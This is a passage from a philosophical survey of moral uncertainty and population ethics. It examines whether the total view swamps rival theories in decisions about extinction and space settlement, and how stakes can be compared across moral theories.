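The rival views limit how much can be at stake. Presentism and necessitarianism count only the loss to a fixed group of people, which stays the same however many others might follow. On the average view, a future population of any size can move the average by no more than the difference between its own average welfare and everyone else's. Variable-value views put a ceiling on the multiplier, which limits the stakes in a similar way. So as the possible future population grows, the stakes on the total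 view eventually exceed those on each of these rivals by any given factor.

To avoid being outweighed, a theory would have to oppose the total view's choice more and more strongly, without limit, as the number of possible future people grew. In the extinction case, it would have to favour risking extinction more strongly the more future people could be lost. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious theory does this, apart from some critical-level views. They do not list theories that give priority to preventing suffering, but some of these also meet the condition.

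The proof only establishes what happens once populations are large enough, so Greaves and Ord use an example to test whether real populations are that large. They suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, or 10,000 centuries, with 7 billion people in each century who live for 100 years. The present generation can give up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime welfare to lower the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. Greaves and Ord compare the total view with a person-affecting view, assuming that both put the same value on a given change in an existing person's welfare.

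- The sacrifice costs present people 0.001 × 7 billion, or the equivalent of 7 million whole lives.
- The future contains 70 trillion lives, so the cut in risk saves 700 million of them in expectation.
- On the person-affecting view, only the cost matters, and refusing is better by 7 million lives.
- On the total view, both matter, and the sacrifice is better by 693 million lives.

The stakes on the total view are therefore 99 times as high. If the person has no credence in other theories, she should favour the sacrifice as long as her credence in the total view is above 1 per cent.

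More generally, let G be the expected number of future generations, each as large and as well off as the present one. Let d be the cut in the probability of extinction and k the share of its welfare that the present generation gives up. The ratio of the stakes is

R = G × d / k − 1

The two options tie when credence in the total view is 1/(R + 1), or k/(G × d). The 1 is added to R because the total view also counts the loss to present people.

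| Future generations (G) | Cut in risk (d) | Sacrifice (k) | R | Credence needed in the total view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 99 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0 | No credence is enough |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 0 | No credence is enough |

When R is zero, the sacrifice loses exactly as much value as it gains even on the total view, so nobody has a reason to make it. With fewer generations or a smaller cut in risk, R is negative and both views imply that we should not make the sacrifice. This happens if Thorstad's constant risk of 20 per cent per century is right, because humanity can then expect to last only about four more centuries.

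At the other extreme, Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives equals about 140 trillion generations of 7 billion. With the same sacrifice and the same cut in risk, a credence in the total view of less than one in a trillion would be enough. Reasonable people's credences in the total view might differ by a factor of a hundred, but their estimates of G and d can differ by much more. So in practice the verdict depends more on how long a person expects humanity to last and how much she thinks her sacrifice would help than on her credence in the total view.

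The difference in stakes is larger in the settlement example. Greaves and Ord imagine colonies on 100,000 planets, each lasting 200,000 years with a tenth of the Earth's population and half its quality of life. Together these are worth 10 million generations on Earth. Settling them would mean sacrificing a tenth of one generation's welfare, so the ratio of the stakes is about 100 million. Even with only ten colonies that last 1,000 years each, the ratio would be 49, and a credence of 2 per cent in the total view would be enough for that view to decide the outcome. These figures assume that the sacrifice is certain to succeed. If the original plan had only a one in a million chance of working, the ratio would fall to 99, the same as in the extinction example.

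All these ratios depend on the common scale for existing people's welfare. If one instead rescales the theories to give each equal influence, swamping becomes much harder, and whether it happens depends on the rescaling method.

### Critical levels

Critical-level views also have stakes that grow without limit, so the total view cannot swamp them. Instead, if they share a scale, a person's credences in them merge. Suppose she has a credence of 40 per cent in the total view and 10 per cent in a view with critical level α. A new person with welfare w then contributes

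0.4w + 0.1(w − α) = 0.5(w − α/5)

She would get the same result from a 50 per cent credence in a single view with critical level α/5. The merged level is always the average of the separate levels, weighted by her credence in each.

When the population is large enough, this merged view decides the outcome, and it may disagree with the total view. Suppose someone has a credence of 1 per cent in the total view and 3 per cent in a view with a critical level of 50. Her merged critical level is 37.5. If future people would each have a welfare of 30, each one counts as a loss, so a larger future population gives her a stronger reason not to bring it about.

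Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to suppose that future lives would be better than the merged level. This assumption is harder to defend if most future minds are digital. A future full of digital minds whose lives were just worth living would be very good on the total view, but very bad in the judgment of someone whose merged level is well above zero.

### The Effective Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The view implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, however large, there is a better, larger population in which everyone's life is barely worth living. Many people reject the total view for this reason. But if they keep some credence in it and follow the expected choiceworthiness rule, they may have to act as though the conclusion were true. Greaves and Ord call this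 the Effective Repugnant Conclusion.

For example, compare 10 billion people at a welfare of 100 with a larger population at a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living. On the total view, the larger population is better if it has more than a trillion members. Suppose someone has a credence of 1 per cent in the total view and 99 per cent in the average view. She counts one point of average welfare as worth 10 billion points of total welfare, because raising the average welfare of 10 billion people by one point adds 10 billion points to their total. For her, the larger population is better if it has more than about 99 trillion members. Her doubts about the total view raise the threshold about a hundredfold, but she should still choose the larger population if it is above that threshold.

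One of Greaves and Ord's three comments on this is that, strictly speaking, the rule implies only a weaker conclusion, in which the lives are barely above the person's merged critical level. They doubt this will satisfy many critics. For some people the merged level is very close to zero, and a high level is also a problem because it counts many good lives as losses.

They also think it is easier to accept that one should act on the Repugnant Conclusion than that it is true. Most rival theories rank the smaller population of excellent lives higher, but only by a modest amount, whereas on the total view the larger population can be better by an arbitrarily large amount. So someone who thinks the conclusion is false still has a reason to act on it. They still expect many people to find acting on it unacceptable.

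Finally, they argue that rescaling the theories' values might prevent swamping in realistic decisions about extinction or space, but does not help here, because the Repugnant Conclusion has always been about imaginary populations of unlimited size.

Someone could take these examples as evidence against the rule itself. Greaves and Ord agree that some cases of swamping are absurd. For example, they agree that a minute credence that it is wonderful to set cats on fire for fun should not govern anyone's behaviour. They think the total view is different because it naturally extends how many people value outcomes when the population is fixed, and because a sizeable minority of specialists accept it. They suggest that an honest enquirer's credence in it should be at least about 1 per cent, so acting on it resembles insuring a house against a fire that will probably never happen. This reply is fair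 for the settlement example, but in their extinction example a credence of 1 per cent gives only a tie.

The Effective Repugnant Conclusion is more troubling because it follows from any credence above zero. Greaves and Ord accept that this may be a reason to change the rule for very low probabilities of very high stakes. They do not think it is a reason to abandon the rule in ordinary cases, though they say rejecting it because of swamping alone is "not unreasonable".

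### People whom our choices do not affect

So far, little has been at stake in humanity's survival on the average view. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas argue that this changes once we count everyone whose existence and welfare do not depend on our choice. They call this group the background population, and it includes past people and animals, and any aliens beyond our reach.

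Suppose that n new people with average welfare w join a background population of Z individuals whose average is c. The overall average changes by

n(w − c)/(n + Z)

If Z is much smaller than n, this is close to w − c, and increasing n has almost no effect. If Z is much larger than n, it is close to n(w − c)/Z, which grows in proportion to n. In that case the average view ranks options as a critical-level view does, with the background average as its critical level. Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable-value views do the same when the background is large enough.

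The actual background population is probably very large. If 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any one time since the dinosaurs died out, and a tenth of them died each year, about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ have lived in total. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. The background population is larger still if there is life elsewhere, because the universe is at least a hundred times as large as the part we could ever reach.

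Tarsney and Thomas calculate how much present welfare it would be worth giving up, on the average view, to avoid a catastrophe. Their example has 10 billion people alive now at a welfare of 1, a possible future of 10¹⁷ people at a welfare of 2, a background average of zero and a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. The last column applies their results to a one-in-a-billion reduction in that chance.

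| View | Background population | Relative importance of avoiding catastrophe | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 2 | 0.0000002% |
| Average | 10¹³ | 4,000 | 0.0004% |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 20 million | 2% |
| Critical-level, at the background average | Any | 20 million | 2% |

The figure of 10¹³ is a very cautious count of past mammals, each weighted by its lifespan and the number of neurons in its cortex. With a background of that size, avoiding catastrophe is two thousand times as important as with no background, but making the future larger would hardly increase that importance. The average view agrees closely with a critical-level view only when the background is much larger than the possible future.

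A defender of the average view could refuse to count anyone whom our choices can no longer affect, since it seems odd that the lives of ancient animals should bear on what we do now. Tarsney and Thomas reply that people who follow such a rule can work against each other even when they share the same theory and information. In their example, Ann must create either a life at welfare 0 that will be over before Ben chooses, or a life at −1 that he will still have to count. Ben then creates either three lives at 5 or one life at 6. If Ann creates the life at 0, Ben ignores it and picks the single life at 6, for an overall average of 3. If she creates the life at −1, he picks the three lives at 5 to dilute it, for an average of 3.5. So Ann creates the life at −1, although both of them would prefer the life at 0 followed by the three at 5.

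This result helps the argument about distant minds only if future lives would be better than the background average. If the background consists mostly of small animals with short lives, its average is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative, so almost any life worth living would raise it. If the background consists mostly of flourishing alien civilisations, human survival could make the universe worse on the average view, by an amount that grows with the number of future humans. The background makes no difference under presentism or necessitarianism, so the argument still relies on swamping against those views.

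### Limits on value, and suffering

Another way to keep the stakes low is to hold that goodness has an upper limit. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to achieve a nearly ideal future, argues that most theories with such a limit work in practice as if they had none. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably a tiny part of the total. Over such a small range, value rises almost in proportion to what humanity adds, even though it may eventually level off.

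The limit makes a practical difference only if it applies to what humanity adds and is low enough for us to come close to it. Even then, the theory has to combine good and bad in one of two ways. It can value them separately, so that happiness is subject to the limit and cannot make up for much suffering. Forethought considers a civilisation spread over 10²² stars that devotes all but one part in 10²² of its resources to good ends. If a single flourishing star system is enough to reach half the maximum value, a single terrible one takes away at least that much. Alternatively, the theory can subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. If the limit applies to how good the world can be but not to how bad, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, and the theory may favour extinction.

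The essay compares three utilitarian views to show how much limits on value can matter. One limits both how good and how bad things can be, another has no limit in either direction, and the third limits only how good things can be. The last two columns give the probability of each outcome under a cautious policy and an ambitious one.

| Outcome | Value with no limits | Value with a limit on good only | Cautious policy | Ambitious policy |
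|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable future | 1 | 1 | 5% | 70% |
| 100 billion happy, free people at any time | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 90% | 0% |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Worst achievable future | −1 | −10,000 | 0% | 10% |

With no limits, the ambitious policy is better than the cautious one, at 0.6 against 0.05. With a limit on good only, the ambitious policy scores about −999, which is far worse than extinction, and the cautious policy scores 0.77. If a person takes these figures at face value and divides her credence between the two views, a credence of about 1 in 1,800 in the limited view is enough to make the cautious policy better. So a theory that is especially sensitive to very bad futures can outweigh the others even at low credence, just as the total view can.

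But the figures assume that both views agree on how much better the best future is than extinction. Forethought thinks it more plausible that they agree on how bad suffering is. If they agree on suffering, the best future is worth 10,000 on the view with no limits, and the person would need a credence of about 85 per cent in the limited view to prefer the cautious policy.

Strict negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts, is the clearest case of unlimited stakes on the other side. Suppose each future life contains on average 12 units of happiness and 2 of suffering. Each life then adds 10 units of value on the total view and subtracts 2 on the negative view. If suffering is equally bad on both views, the total view prevails unless the person's credence in the negative view is more than five times her credence in the total view. If the average suffering is 8 units instead, the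 negative view prevails when her credence in it is more than half her credence in the total view. The number of future lives does not affect either result, because it multiplies the stakes on both views equally.

Swamping therefore gives theories with unlimited stakes more influence than their rivals, but it does not settle disagreements among those theories or show that survival should come first. According to Forethought, on views that set no limit on value, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value available in the galaxies we could reach. Achieving the rest would require both more resources and the right use of them, and theories of welfare disagree about what the right use is. A universe full of blissful machines without friendship or knowledge might be nearly perfect if welfare is pleasure, and nearly worthless otherwise.

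### Whether high stakes create a duty

Even someone who agrees that a larger or happier future would be better can deny that she has a duty to bring it about. She may think people have rights she must not violate, or that morality leaves her free to pursue her own projects. Greaves and MacAskill reply with their stakes-sensitivity argument, which holds that when one option is vastly better than the others, such considerations become insignificant in comparison and a person ought to do what is best.

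Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, accepts that the distant future matters most to how good our options are, but he rejects this argument. He starts with a case from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks. The station is broadcasting a World Cup match that ends in an hour, and we can't free him before then without interrupting the broadcast. Many people think we should rescue him however many viewers this annoys. But if every viewer's enjoyment has some value, leaving him there is better overall when the audience is large enough. So it seems permissible to refuse to do what is best, even when the difference in value is enormous.

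The case is limited because it compares agony with mild annoyance, while future people have whole lives at stake. Each may have only a tiny chance of benefiting from what we do now, but Mogensen does not think this makes their interests trivial. If it did, we would have to save one dying patient rather than vaccinate millions of people who each had a small chance of catching a fatal disease.

His main argument instead relies on the fact that our choices determine who will exist. In one example, Hiroko has an infection that will make her child blind if she conceives now. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be able to see. Most people would say that she ought to wait, but the blind child would have a good life and would not otherwise exist, so conceiving now does not make that child worse off. Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better but doubts that it is a duty.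 Hiroko could permissibly have the blind child if her only alternative were to have no child, and she could permissibly have no child if her only alternative were to have the sighted one. He argues that anyone who thinks she may not choose the blind child over the sighted one must explain why, and he finds the available explanations unconvincing.

The stakes of a single choice like Hiroko's are modest. But if she may choose the less happy child once, Mogensen sees no reason to forbid it each time she faces the same choice. Over enough repetitions, the total difference in value can become arbitrarily large. If she has no duty to choose the happier child, there may also be no duty to replace the people of the far future with happier ones.

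Mogensen explains how so much value can fail to create a duty by distinguishing what a reason can justify from what it can require. The chance to save a stranger's life at great risk to oneself justifies breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch. But it does not require anyone to take the risk, even someone who would otherwise spend the afternoon playing video games. The promise does require that person to give up the video games. Mogensen suggests that the happiness of a possible person can justify an act but never require it. A couple may have a child who will be happy, even if this makes others somewhat worse off, but they do no wrong by having none.

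Miserable lives need different treatment, since most people think it wrong to create a child who will only suffer. If we have a duty to prevent such lives, and the happiness of other people cannot count against that duty, we may have a duty to end all sentient life, because some people in every generation will suffer terribly. Mogensen avoids this conclusion by letting the happy lives justify the risk of the miserable ones. It is then permissible for humanity to continue, though the happiness of future people does not create a duty to do so.

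His view seriously challenges the claim that high stakes always create a duty, but it depends on a verdict about Hiroko that many people reject. It also offers limited help to someone who is morally uncertain. If she thinks protecting the distant future is either her duty or merely permissible, she risks doing wrong only by refusing. Her uncertainty counts against helping the future only if she has some credence in a theory on which helping would be wrong, for example because people alive now have a stronger claim on her help.

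## Whether stakes can be compared across moral theories

Swamping can happen only if a single scale measures the stakes on the total view and on its rivals. To show how much depends on that scale, Greaves and Ord imagine someone who gives equal credence to the total and average views and must choose between two populations.

| Population | People | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
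| A | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| B | 16 | 25 | 400 |

If a point of average welfare counts for as much as a point of total welfare, B is better by ½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5. But we could multiply all the average view's numbers by a million, so that A scores 50 million and B 25 million. The average view would still rank every pair of populations as before, and the ratios between its differences would stay the same, but A would now be better by about 12.5 million.

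The choice between human and elephant units raised a similar problem. In that case, a person unsure only about the facts could use her own experience to fix the unit, but someone unsure which of two moral theories is right may have nothing comparable to hold constant.

### The case that no comparison exists

Some philosophers, such as James Hudson and Edward Gracely, hold that the stakes on different theories are never comparable, and John Broome thinks they almost never are. The most general argument for this view is that the judgements that make up a theory don't fix the size of its unit of value. Suppose that, on some theory, a guarantee of B is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. The value of B then lies halfway between the values of A and C. Enough consistent judgements of this kind fix the ratio between any two differences in value, but not the size of the unit, because they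 compare options only with one another, and never with options as a rival theory values them.

Makins distinguishes this scale problem from a deeper one, which he calls the reference problem. Two forms of prioritarianism that give different weights to the worse off agree about what kind of thing moral value is and lack only a common scale. The reference problem arises when theories disagree about what there is to measure. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only virtue does. Neither theory provides a way to convert happiness into virtue, so averaging their values looks like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

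Hedden argues in *Does MITE Make Right?* that stakes are hard to compare even between closely related theories, such as the view that total happiness matters and the view that average happiness matters. He imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If a point of average happiness counts the same as a point of total happiness, a person should adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999 per cent sure of the average view. Giving average happiness more weight would change this verdict, but the total view would still prevail if the population increase were large enough. Hedden objects that nothing in either theory determines where that threshold should be.

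MacAskill and colleagues reply that hard cases show only that some comparisons fail, while others seem easy. If Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous, we understand that she thinks more is at stake than before. A sceptic could say that only theft's place in her ranking of wrongs has changed. MacAskill and colleagues answer that rankings alone cannot explain why someone who thinks eating chicken is probably fine might still refuse it because it might be wrong. This will not persuade Hedden, who has few intuitions about what morally uncertain people should do.

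Still, the argument about units would rule out every comparison, including Laura's, so either the argument or our ordinary way of talking must be mistaken. MacAskill and colleagues think the argument wrongly assumes that a moral theory is only a ranking of options and gambles. A theory also explains why things matter, and two theories can share part of that explanation.

### Matching theories where they agree

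The most natural way to use such shared parts is to pick something two theories agree on and give it the same value under both. Presentism and the total view agree about what makes a life go well but disagree about whose lives count, so an extra year of happiness for someone alive now can have the same value under each. The foundation director's calculation and Greaves and Ord's extinction example both used this method. It works best when two views differ on a single issue, so premise 4 of the argument about distant minds is fairly secure for someone whose only doubt is whether possible people count.

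For other pairs of theories, there may be several ways to match their scales that give conflicting results. Andrew Sepielli once proposed finding three outcomes that two theories rank in the same order, with the same ratio between the differences, and giving each outcome the same number on both theories. Hedden applies this to one-person worlds where the person's welfare is 10, 4 or 2. The total and average views agree about these worlds, so both can assign them 10, 4 and 2. But the two views agree just as much about worlds with two people who both have welfare 10, 4 or 2, where the averages are still 10, 4 and 2 but the totals are 20, 8 and 4. Matching the theories on these worlds instead would make a point on the average view count twice as much as before, relative to a point on the total view.

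In Hedden's population case, if we match the theories at one person, someone should reject the policy only if she is more than 99.99999999 per cent sure of the average view. If we instead match them at the existing population of 6 billion, so that one more point of welfare for everyone has the same value on both, the threshold falls to about 67 per cent. Matching at the present population seems more sensible to someone choosing now, but nothing in either theory supports choosing it.

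Some moral theories may not agree on anything that could be used to compare their stakes. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that a third theory can sometimes make two others comparable. For example, Abel is unsure whether pleasure, accomplishment or both have value, but he is certain how to weigh them against each other if both do. He can use that exchange rate to compare the view that only pleasure matters with the view that only accomplishment does. Beth has the same doubts, but thinks that if both matter, no amount of one is better than, worse than or equal to any amount of the other. She therefore has no exchange rate to use, though she seems to have made no mistake.

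Sepielli later suggested comparing theories through related ideas such as blame. If two theories assign the same blame for an act, perhaps they give equal weight to the reasons against it. Hedden points out that theories can differ about blame for reasons unrelated to how wrong an act is. A theory might imply that nobody deserves blame, because nobody has free will, and that murder is still a grave wrong.

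### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues instead argue that choiceworthiness has its own scale, which is the same for all theories. *The Hard Problem* describes MacAskill's analogy with electric charge, which physicists can measure in coulombs or faradays without changing how much charge an object has. If choiceworthiness is like this, a theory implies how strong our reasons are, and two theories can imply the same comparisons among options but different strengths.

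On this account, "the total view" names a family of theories. One member might imply that the difference in value between populations A and B is three times as large as some member of the average family implies, while other pairs give other ratios. A morally uncertain person divides her credence among all these theories.

A universal scale would explain how a comparison between moral theories could be true or false, but not which comparisons are true. Makins says that defenders of such a scale need to describe it adequately and show that it exists, and he regards both as open questions. Physicists can measure an object's electric charge by its effects, but no one has a similar test for the strength of a moral reason.

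### Comparisons the agent constructs

Another way to compare stakes is to start from choices. Suppose the choice between veal and a vegetarian wrap matters a hundred times as much on Peter Singer's view as on traditional morality. According to Jacob Ross, this means, among other things, that someone undecided between the two views should order the wrap if and only if her credence in Singer's is above about 1 per cent.

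Stefan Riedener has proved that if a person's judgements about what to do under moral uncertainty meet certain standards of consistency, and each theory's ranking of options does too, then there is a way to choose each theory's unit so that her judgements match the expected choiceworthiness rule. Some philosophers add that she may adopt any of a wide range of exchange rates between theories, much as subjective Bayesians hold that people may reasonably start with different credences.

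Hedden considers this circular if the rule is supposed to tell a person what to do, because she has to know what to do in some cases before she can work out the exchange rate. He accepts that the rule could still keep her judgements consistent, as ordinary decision theory does for preferences. But people come to decision theory with many preferences, and he doubts that they have many firm judgements about moral uncertainty.

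Consistency alone can considerably limit how someone compares stakes across theories. In Greaves and Ord's extinction example, the stakes are 99 times as high on the total view as on the person-affecting view, if both value present lives equally. Suppose someone with a credence of 5 per cent in the total view and 95 per cent in the person-affecting view refuses the sacrifice. Her choice makes sense if she treats the stakes as less than 19 times as high on the total view, and so counts a unit of value on that view as less than about a fifth of a unit on the other. In the space settlement example the ratio was about 100 million, so at an exchange rate of about a fifth she should still accept the sacrifice. To refuse it as well, she would have to treat saving a present life as more than 5 million times as important on the person-affecting view as on the total view, although the two views agree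 about why such a life matters. Even if she chooses the exchange rate herself, as long as she keeps to it she will have to follow the total view when enough lives are at stake.

### Amplified theories

One theory is an amplified version of another if it makes every difference in choiceworthiness larger by the same factor. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with Sophie, who used to think that everyone's welfare matters but that her relationships make the welfare of her family and friends matter more. She now believes that everyone counts equally, and she could have reached that view in two ways. On what they call Benthamite utilitarianism, relationships add no value, so her family matters less than she thought. On kinship utilitarianism, she stands in a morally important relationship to every human being, so strangers matter more than she thought. Both versions recommend the same actions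 to someone certain of them. But if Sophie has 20 per cent credence in one of them and 80 per cent in a non-consequentialist theory, she should follow utilitarianism more often when it is the kinship version.

If all theories share a universal scale, there is a version of each theory with its stakes multiplied by any given number, including a trillion. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that this exposes the expected choiceworthiness rule to extreme swamping. He illustrates this with a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a high-stakes one.

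| Option | Moderate theory | High-stakes theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
| Second | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 |

The rule favours the second option even though the person is 99.999 per cent sure that the first is better.

Baker thinks we have little basis for ruling out amplified theories. When philosophers choose between moral theories, they mostly look at what each implies about cases and how well it explains those implications. A theory and its amplified versions have the same implications and, by Baker's definition, the same explanations. Simplicity doesn't favor the original, because an amplified version is just as general and includes no additional kinds of thing. He argues that amplified theories differ in this respect from wild factual claims, which usually explain the evidence worse than ordinary ones. That leaves raw intuition,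 which Baker doubts can exclude every amplified version of every theory.

Baker also argues that we can't ignore these theories on the grounds that we know they are false. Suppose multiplying a theory's stakes by some number k makes it just barely fanatical. Someone who rejects that version for being fanatical would probably also have rejected a version with a multiplier slightly below k for the same reason, and she would have been mistaken. Her judgement is therefore too unreliable to count as knowledge, much as a person who glances at a hall with exactly fifty people in it doesn't know that there are at least fifty. But that person may well know that there are at least twenty. Similarly, the argument shows only that we can't exclude theories close to the boundary, so he has to rely on his first argument for multipliers far above k.

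Sophie's example suggests an answer. The two versions of utilitarianism differ in their explanations, and she might find it hard to believe in special relationships with billions of strangers. If every amplified version needed such a ground, evidence could count against the more amplified ones, since nobody has described a relationship that would multiply the value of a stranger's welfare by a trillion. But the universal scale permits amplified versions without any further ground.

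Ross replies that these theories deserve very low credence, which Greaves and Ord find quite reasonable. But low credence is enough only if credence falls faster than the stakes rise. Suppose someone considers versions of a theory that multiply the stakes by 1, 10, 100 and so on without end. For each version, the table shows the multiplier times her credence in that version, given that some version of the theory is true. Each row assumes that her credence falls at a different rate with each tenfold increase in the stakes.

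| Credence falls each time to | ×1 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 | Sum over all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 | Infinite |
| A tenth | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Infinite |
| A hundredth | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.0099 | 0.00099 | 1.1 |

In the second row, her credence in the version with a multiplier of a million is below one in a million, but that version still adds as much to the calculation as the original does. In the third row, all the amplified versions together increase the theory's influence by only about a tenth. Ross's reply therefore works if credence falls steeply enough as the multiplier grows. Such a steep fall seems reasonable, although none of the usual grounds for preferring one moral theory to another requires it.

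Amplified versions also matter less when every theory has them. If a person spreads her credence over the multipliers in the same way for presentism as for the total view, and the sums are finite, the stakes on both rise by the same factor and her choices do not change. Amplification matters when she spreads her credence over the multipliers differently for different theories, or when the sums are infinite and she can no longer compare them.

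A multiplier of zero is also possible, and produces a theory on which all options are equally good. Greaves and Ord note that someone with a credence of 0.999 in such a theory, and the remaining credence split equally between two other theories, should choose exactly as if she had a credence of one half in each of those two.

Rejecting every amplified theory, meaning one whose values have been multiplied by an arbitrary number, does not remove the argument about distant minds. The ordinary total view has high stakes in decisions about extinction because it counts future people in the same way as present ones, so it can still determine what a person should do.

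### Judging the options directly

Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in 2020 that a morally uncertain person could avoid comparing theories. The person would divide her credence among possible values for how choiceworthy each option really is, whatever the true theory turns out to be, rather than among the theories. An option's expected choiceworthiness is then the sum of each possible value times her credence in that value. Since all the values are estimates of the same quantity, she seems not to need comparisons across theories.

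Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that the problem returns when someone has to decide which numbers to consider. Suppose she wonders whether to eat fish, and finds one set of numerical values endorsed by Singer and another by W. D. Ross, an earlier philosopher who believed in several distinct moral duties. Even if she ignores the theories behind the numbers, she has no reason to think Singer's unit is the same size as Ross's.

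Aboodi thinks the method can work for someone who builds all the hypotheses herself. In his example, Inti wants to eat a fish, but her intuitions conflict about how much animal suffering matters. If it is negligible, eating the fish scores 1 and avoiding it scores −1, because she would miss a meal she craves. If it matters as much as human suffering, eating the fish scores −6 and avoiding it still scores −1, because her disappointment is equally bad under both hypotheses. If she considers the two hypotheses equally likely, the expected score is −2.5 for eating the fish and −1 for avoiding it, so she should not eat it.

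The comparison is justified because Inti holds the badness of her disappointment constant. But she could do the same if she thought of the two hypotheses as moral theories, so dropping the word "theory" gains her little. The foundation director is in Inti's position if she works out for herself what follows from counting future lives or not counting them. If she instead defers to two philosophers whose views she cannot break down this way, Carr's approach does not give her an exchange rate between those views.

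Some moral views don't specify how much worse one act is than another. The Ten Commandments, for example, forbid certain acts without ranking them by degree. A theory that only ranks options could imply that giving $4,999 to a malaria charity is worse than giving $5,000, and that bombing a school is worse than either, but not that the bombing is much worse. *The Hard Problem* calls this absurd. The paper suggests that most theories that seem only to rank options really have imprecise values. A theory's value for an option may be a range, just as Chile's latitude is a range from 17 to 56 degrees south. However, when a theory really does only rank options, the available decision rules tend to forbid very little.

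### Desires on the supposition that a theory is true

Makins's proposal covers views without numbers as well. He would have a person ask how much she would want each option, all things considered, if a given theory were true. The expected desirability of an option A is

ED(A) = d(A | T₁) × P(T₁) + d(A | T₂) × P(T₂) + … + d(A | Tₙ) × P(Tₙ)

where d(A | T₁) is the strength of her desire for A on the supposition that T₁ is true. For example, she might be deciding whether to tell a friend that he sings terribly. One view in which she has some credence tells her to make him happy, and another simply forbids lying. The second gives no measure of how bad a lie is, but she can still imagine that it is true and consider how much she would then want to be honest. All the numbers describe the desires of one person, so there are no separate moral scales to align.

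The philosopher Richard Bradley objects that it makes no sense to compare a desire on one supposition with a desire on another, because a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things. Makins replies that people compare beliefs across suppositions all the time. For example, we can ask whether rain in London tomorrow is more likely, given rain in Leeds, than tuberculosis is, given a positive test. Questions about desires may be harder to answer, but he sees no reason to think them meaningless.

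Under this proposal, whether the total view swamps its rival depends on how a person's desires grow with the number of lives at stake. In the extinction example, suppose she would want the sacrifice only ten times as strongly if the total view were true as she would want to refuse it if the person-affecting view were true. She should then make the sacrifice only if her credence in the total view is above about 9 per cent, instead of 1 per cent. If her desire is no stronger in the space settlement example, the threshold stays at about 9 per cent, even though the stakes on the total view are about a million times higher. But if her desires grow in proportion to the number of lives, the total view swamps its rival as before.

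Makins admits this, but thinks such a person has no cause to complain, since her choices reflect what she cares about. He thinks the real fault of the expected choiceworthiness rule is that it forces everyone to be swamped, including people whose concern for morality has limits. Instrumental rationality is about choosing suitable means to one's ends, and it does not require anyone to care about morality to any particular degree.

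So the method prevents swamping only if the agent's desires are moderate. That is a good answer for someone who asks whether she is irrational not to devote her life to distant minds. It helps the foundation director less if she wants to do whatever is morally best and asks how strongly she should want it. She wants her desires to match what is at stake on each theory, which requires the comparison between theories that Makins hoped to avoid. His method also permits the choices of someone who would care only about himself whichever theory were true, though Makins adds that we can still criticise such a person morally.

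### Views that need no comparison

Externalists about moral uncertainty, such as Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, hold that people ought to do what the true moral theory requires, whether or not they believe it. This fits many of our judgements about others. For example, we do not think a cruel act becomes right because the person doing it is confident in a cruel morality.

Asking for further guidance is also somewhat odd. Risberg, in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, considers the question "I don't know what I ought to do—now what ought I to do?" The speaker has just said that she does not know this, so it is unclear what she is asking. Defenders of the expected choiceworthiness rule take her to be asking about a different "ought", which depends on her moral credences. Hedden tentatively suggests that this "ought" has no important role in moral theory, although he accepts one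 that depends on her beliefs about ordinary facts. For example, if she thinks some pills are probably painkillers but might be rat poison, that clearly affects whether she should give them to a friend.

Greaves and Ord call externalism "singularly unhelpful" to people who are morally uncertain, though its defenders say there is no more helpful answer to give. It also requires a sharp line between moral and factual doubt, which is hard to draw in cases like the earlier one, where the diner could not tell why she doubted that chickens are persons. Externalism does not show that the argument about distant minds is wrong. The director should count future lives in full if the total view is true, even if she is 99 per cent sure that it is false, and she should ignore them if presentism is true. Her doubt about whether computers can feel anything still enters the calculation, because that is a question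 of fact.

Under the other approach, My Favourite Theory, a person should follow the moral theory in which she has the highest credence. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014. It needs no common scale, and it works with theories that only rank options or list prohibitions. It also accommodates theories on which giving away most of one's money is admirable but optional, which the expected choiceworthiness rule has difficulty representing. Baker considers it an advantage that no theory can determine what a person should do merely because it assigns enormous stakes to the choice.

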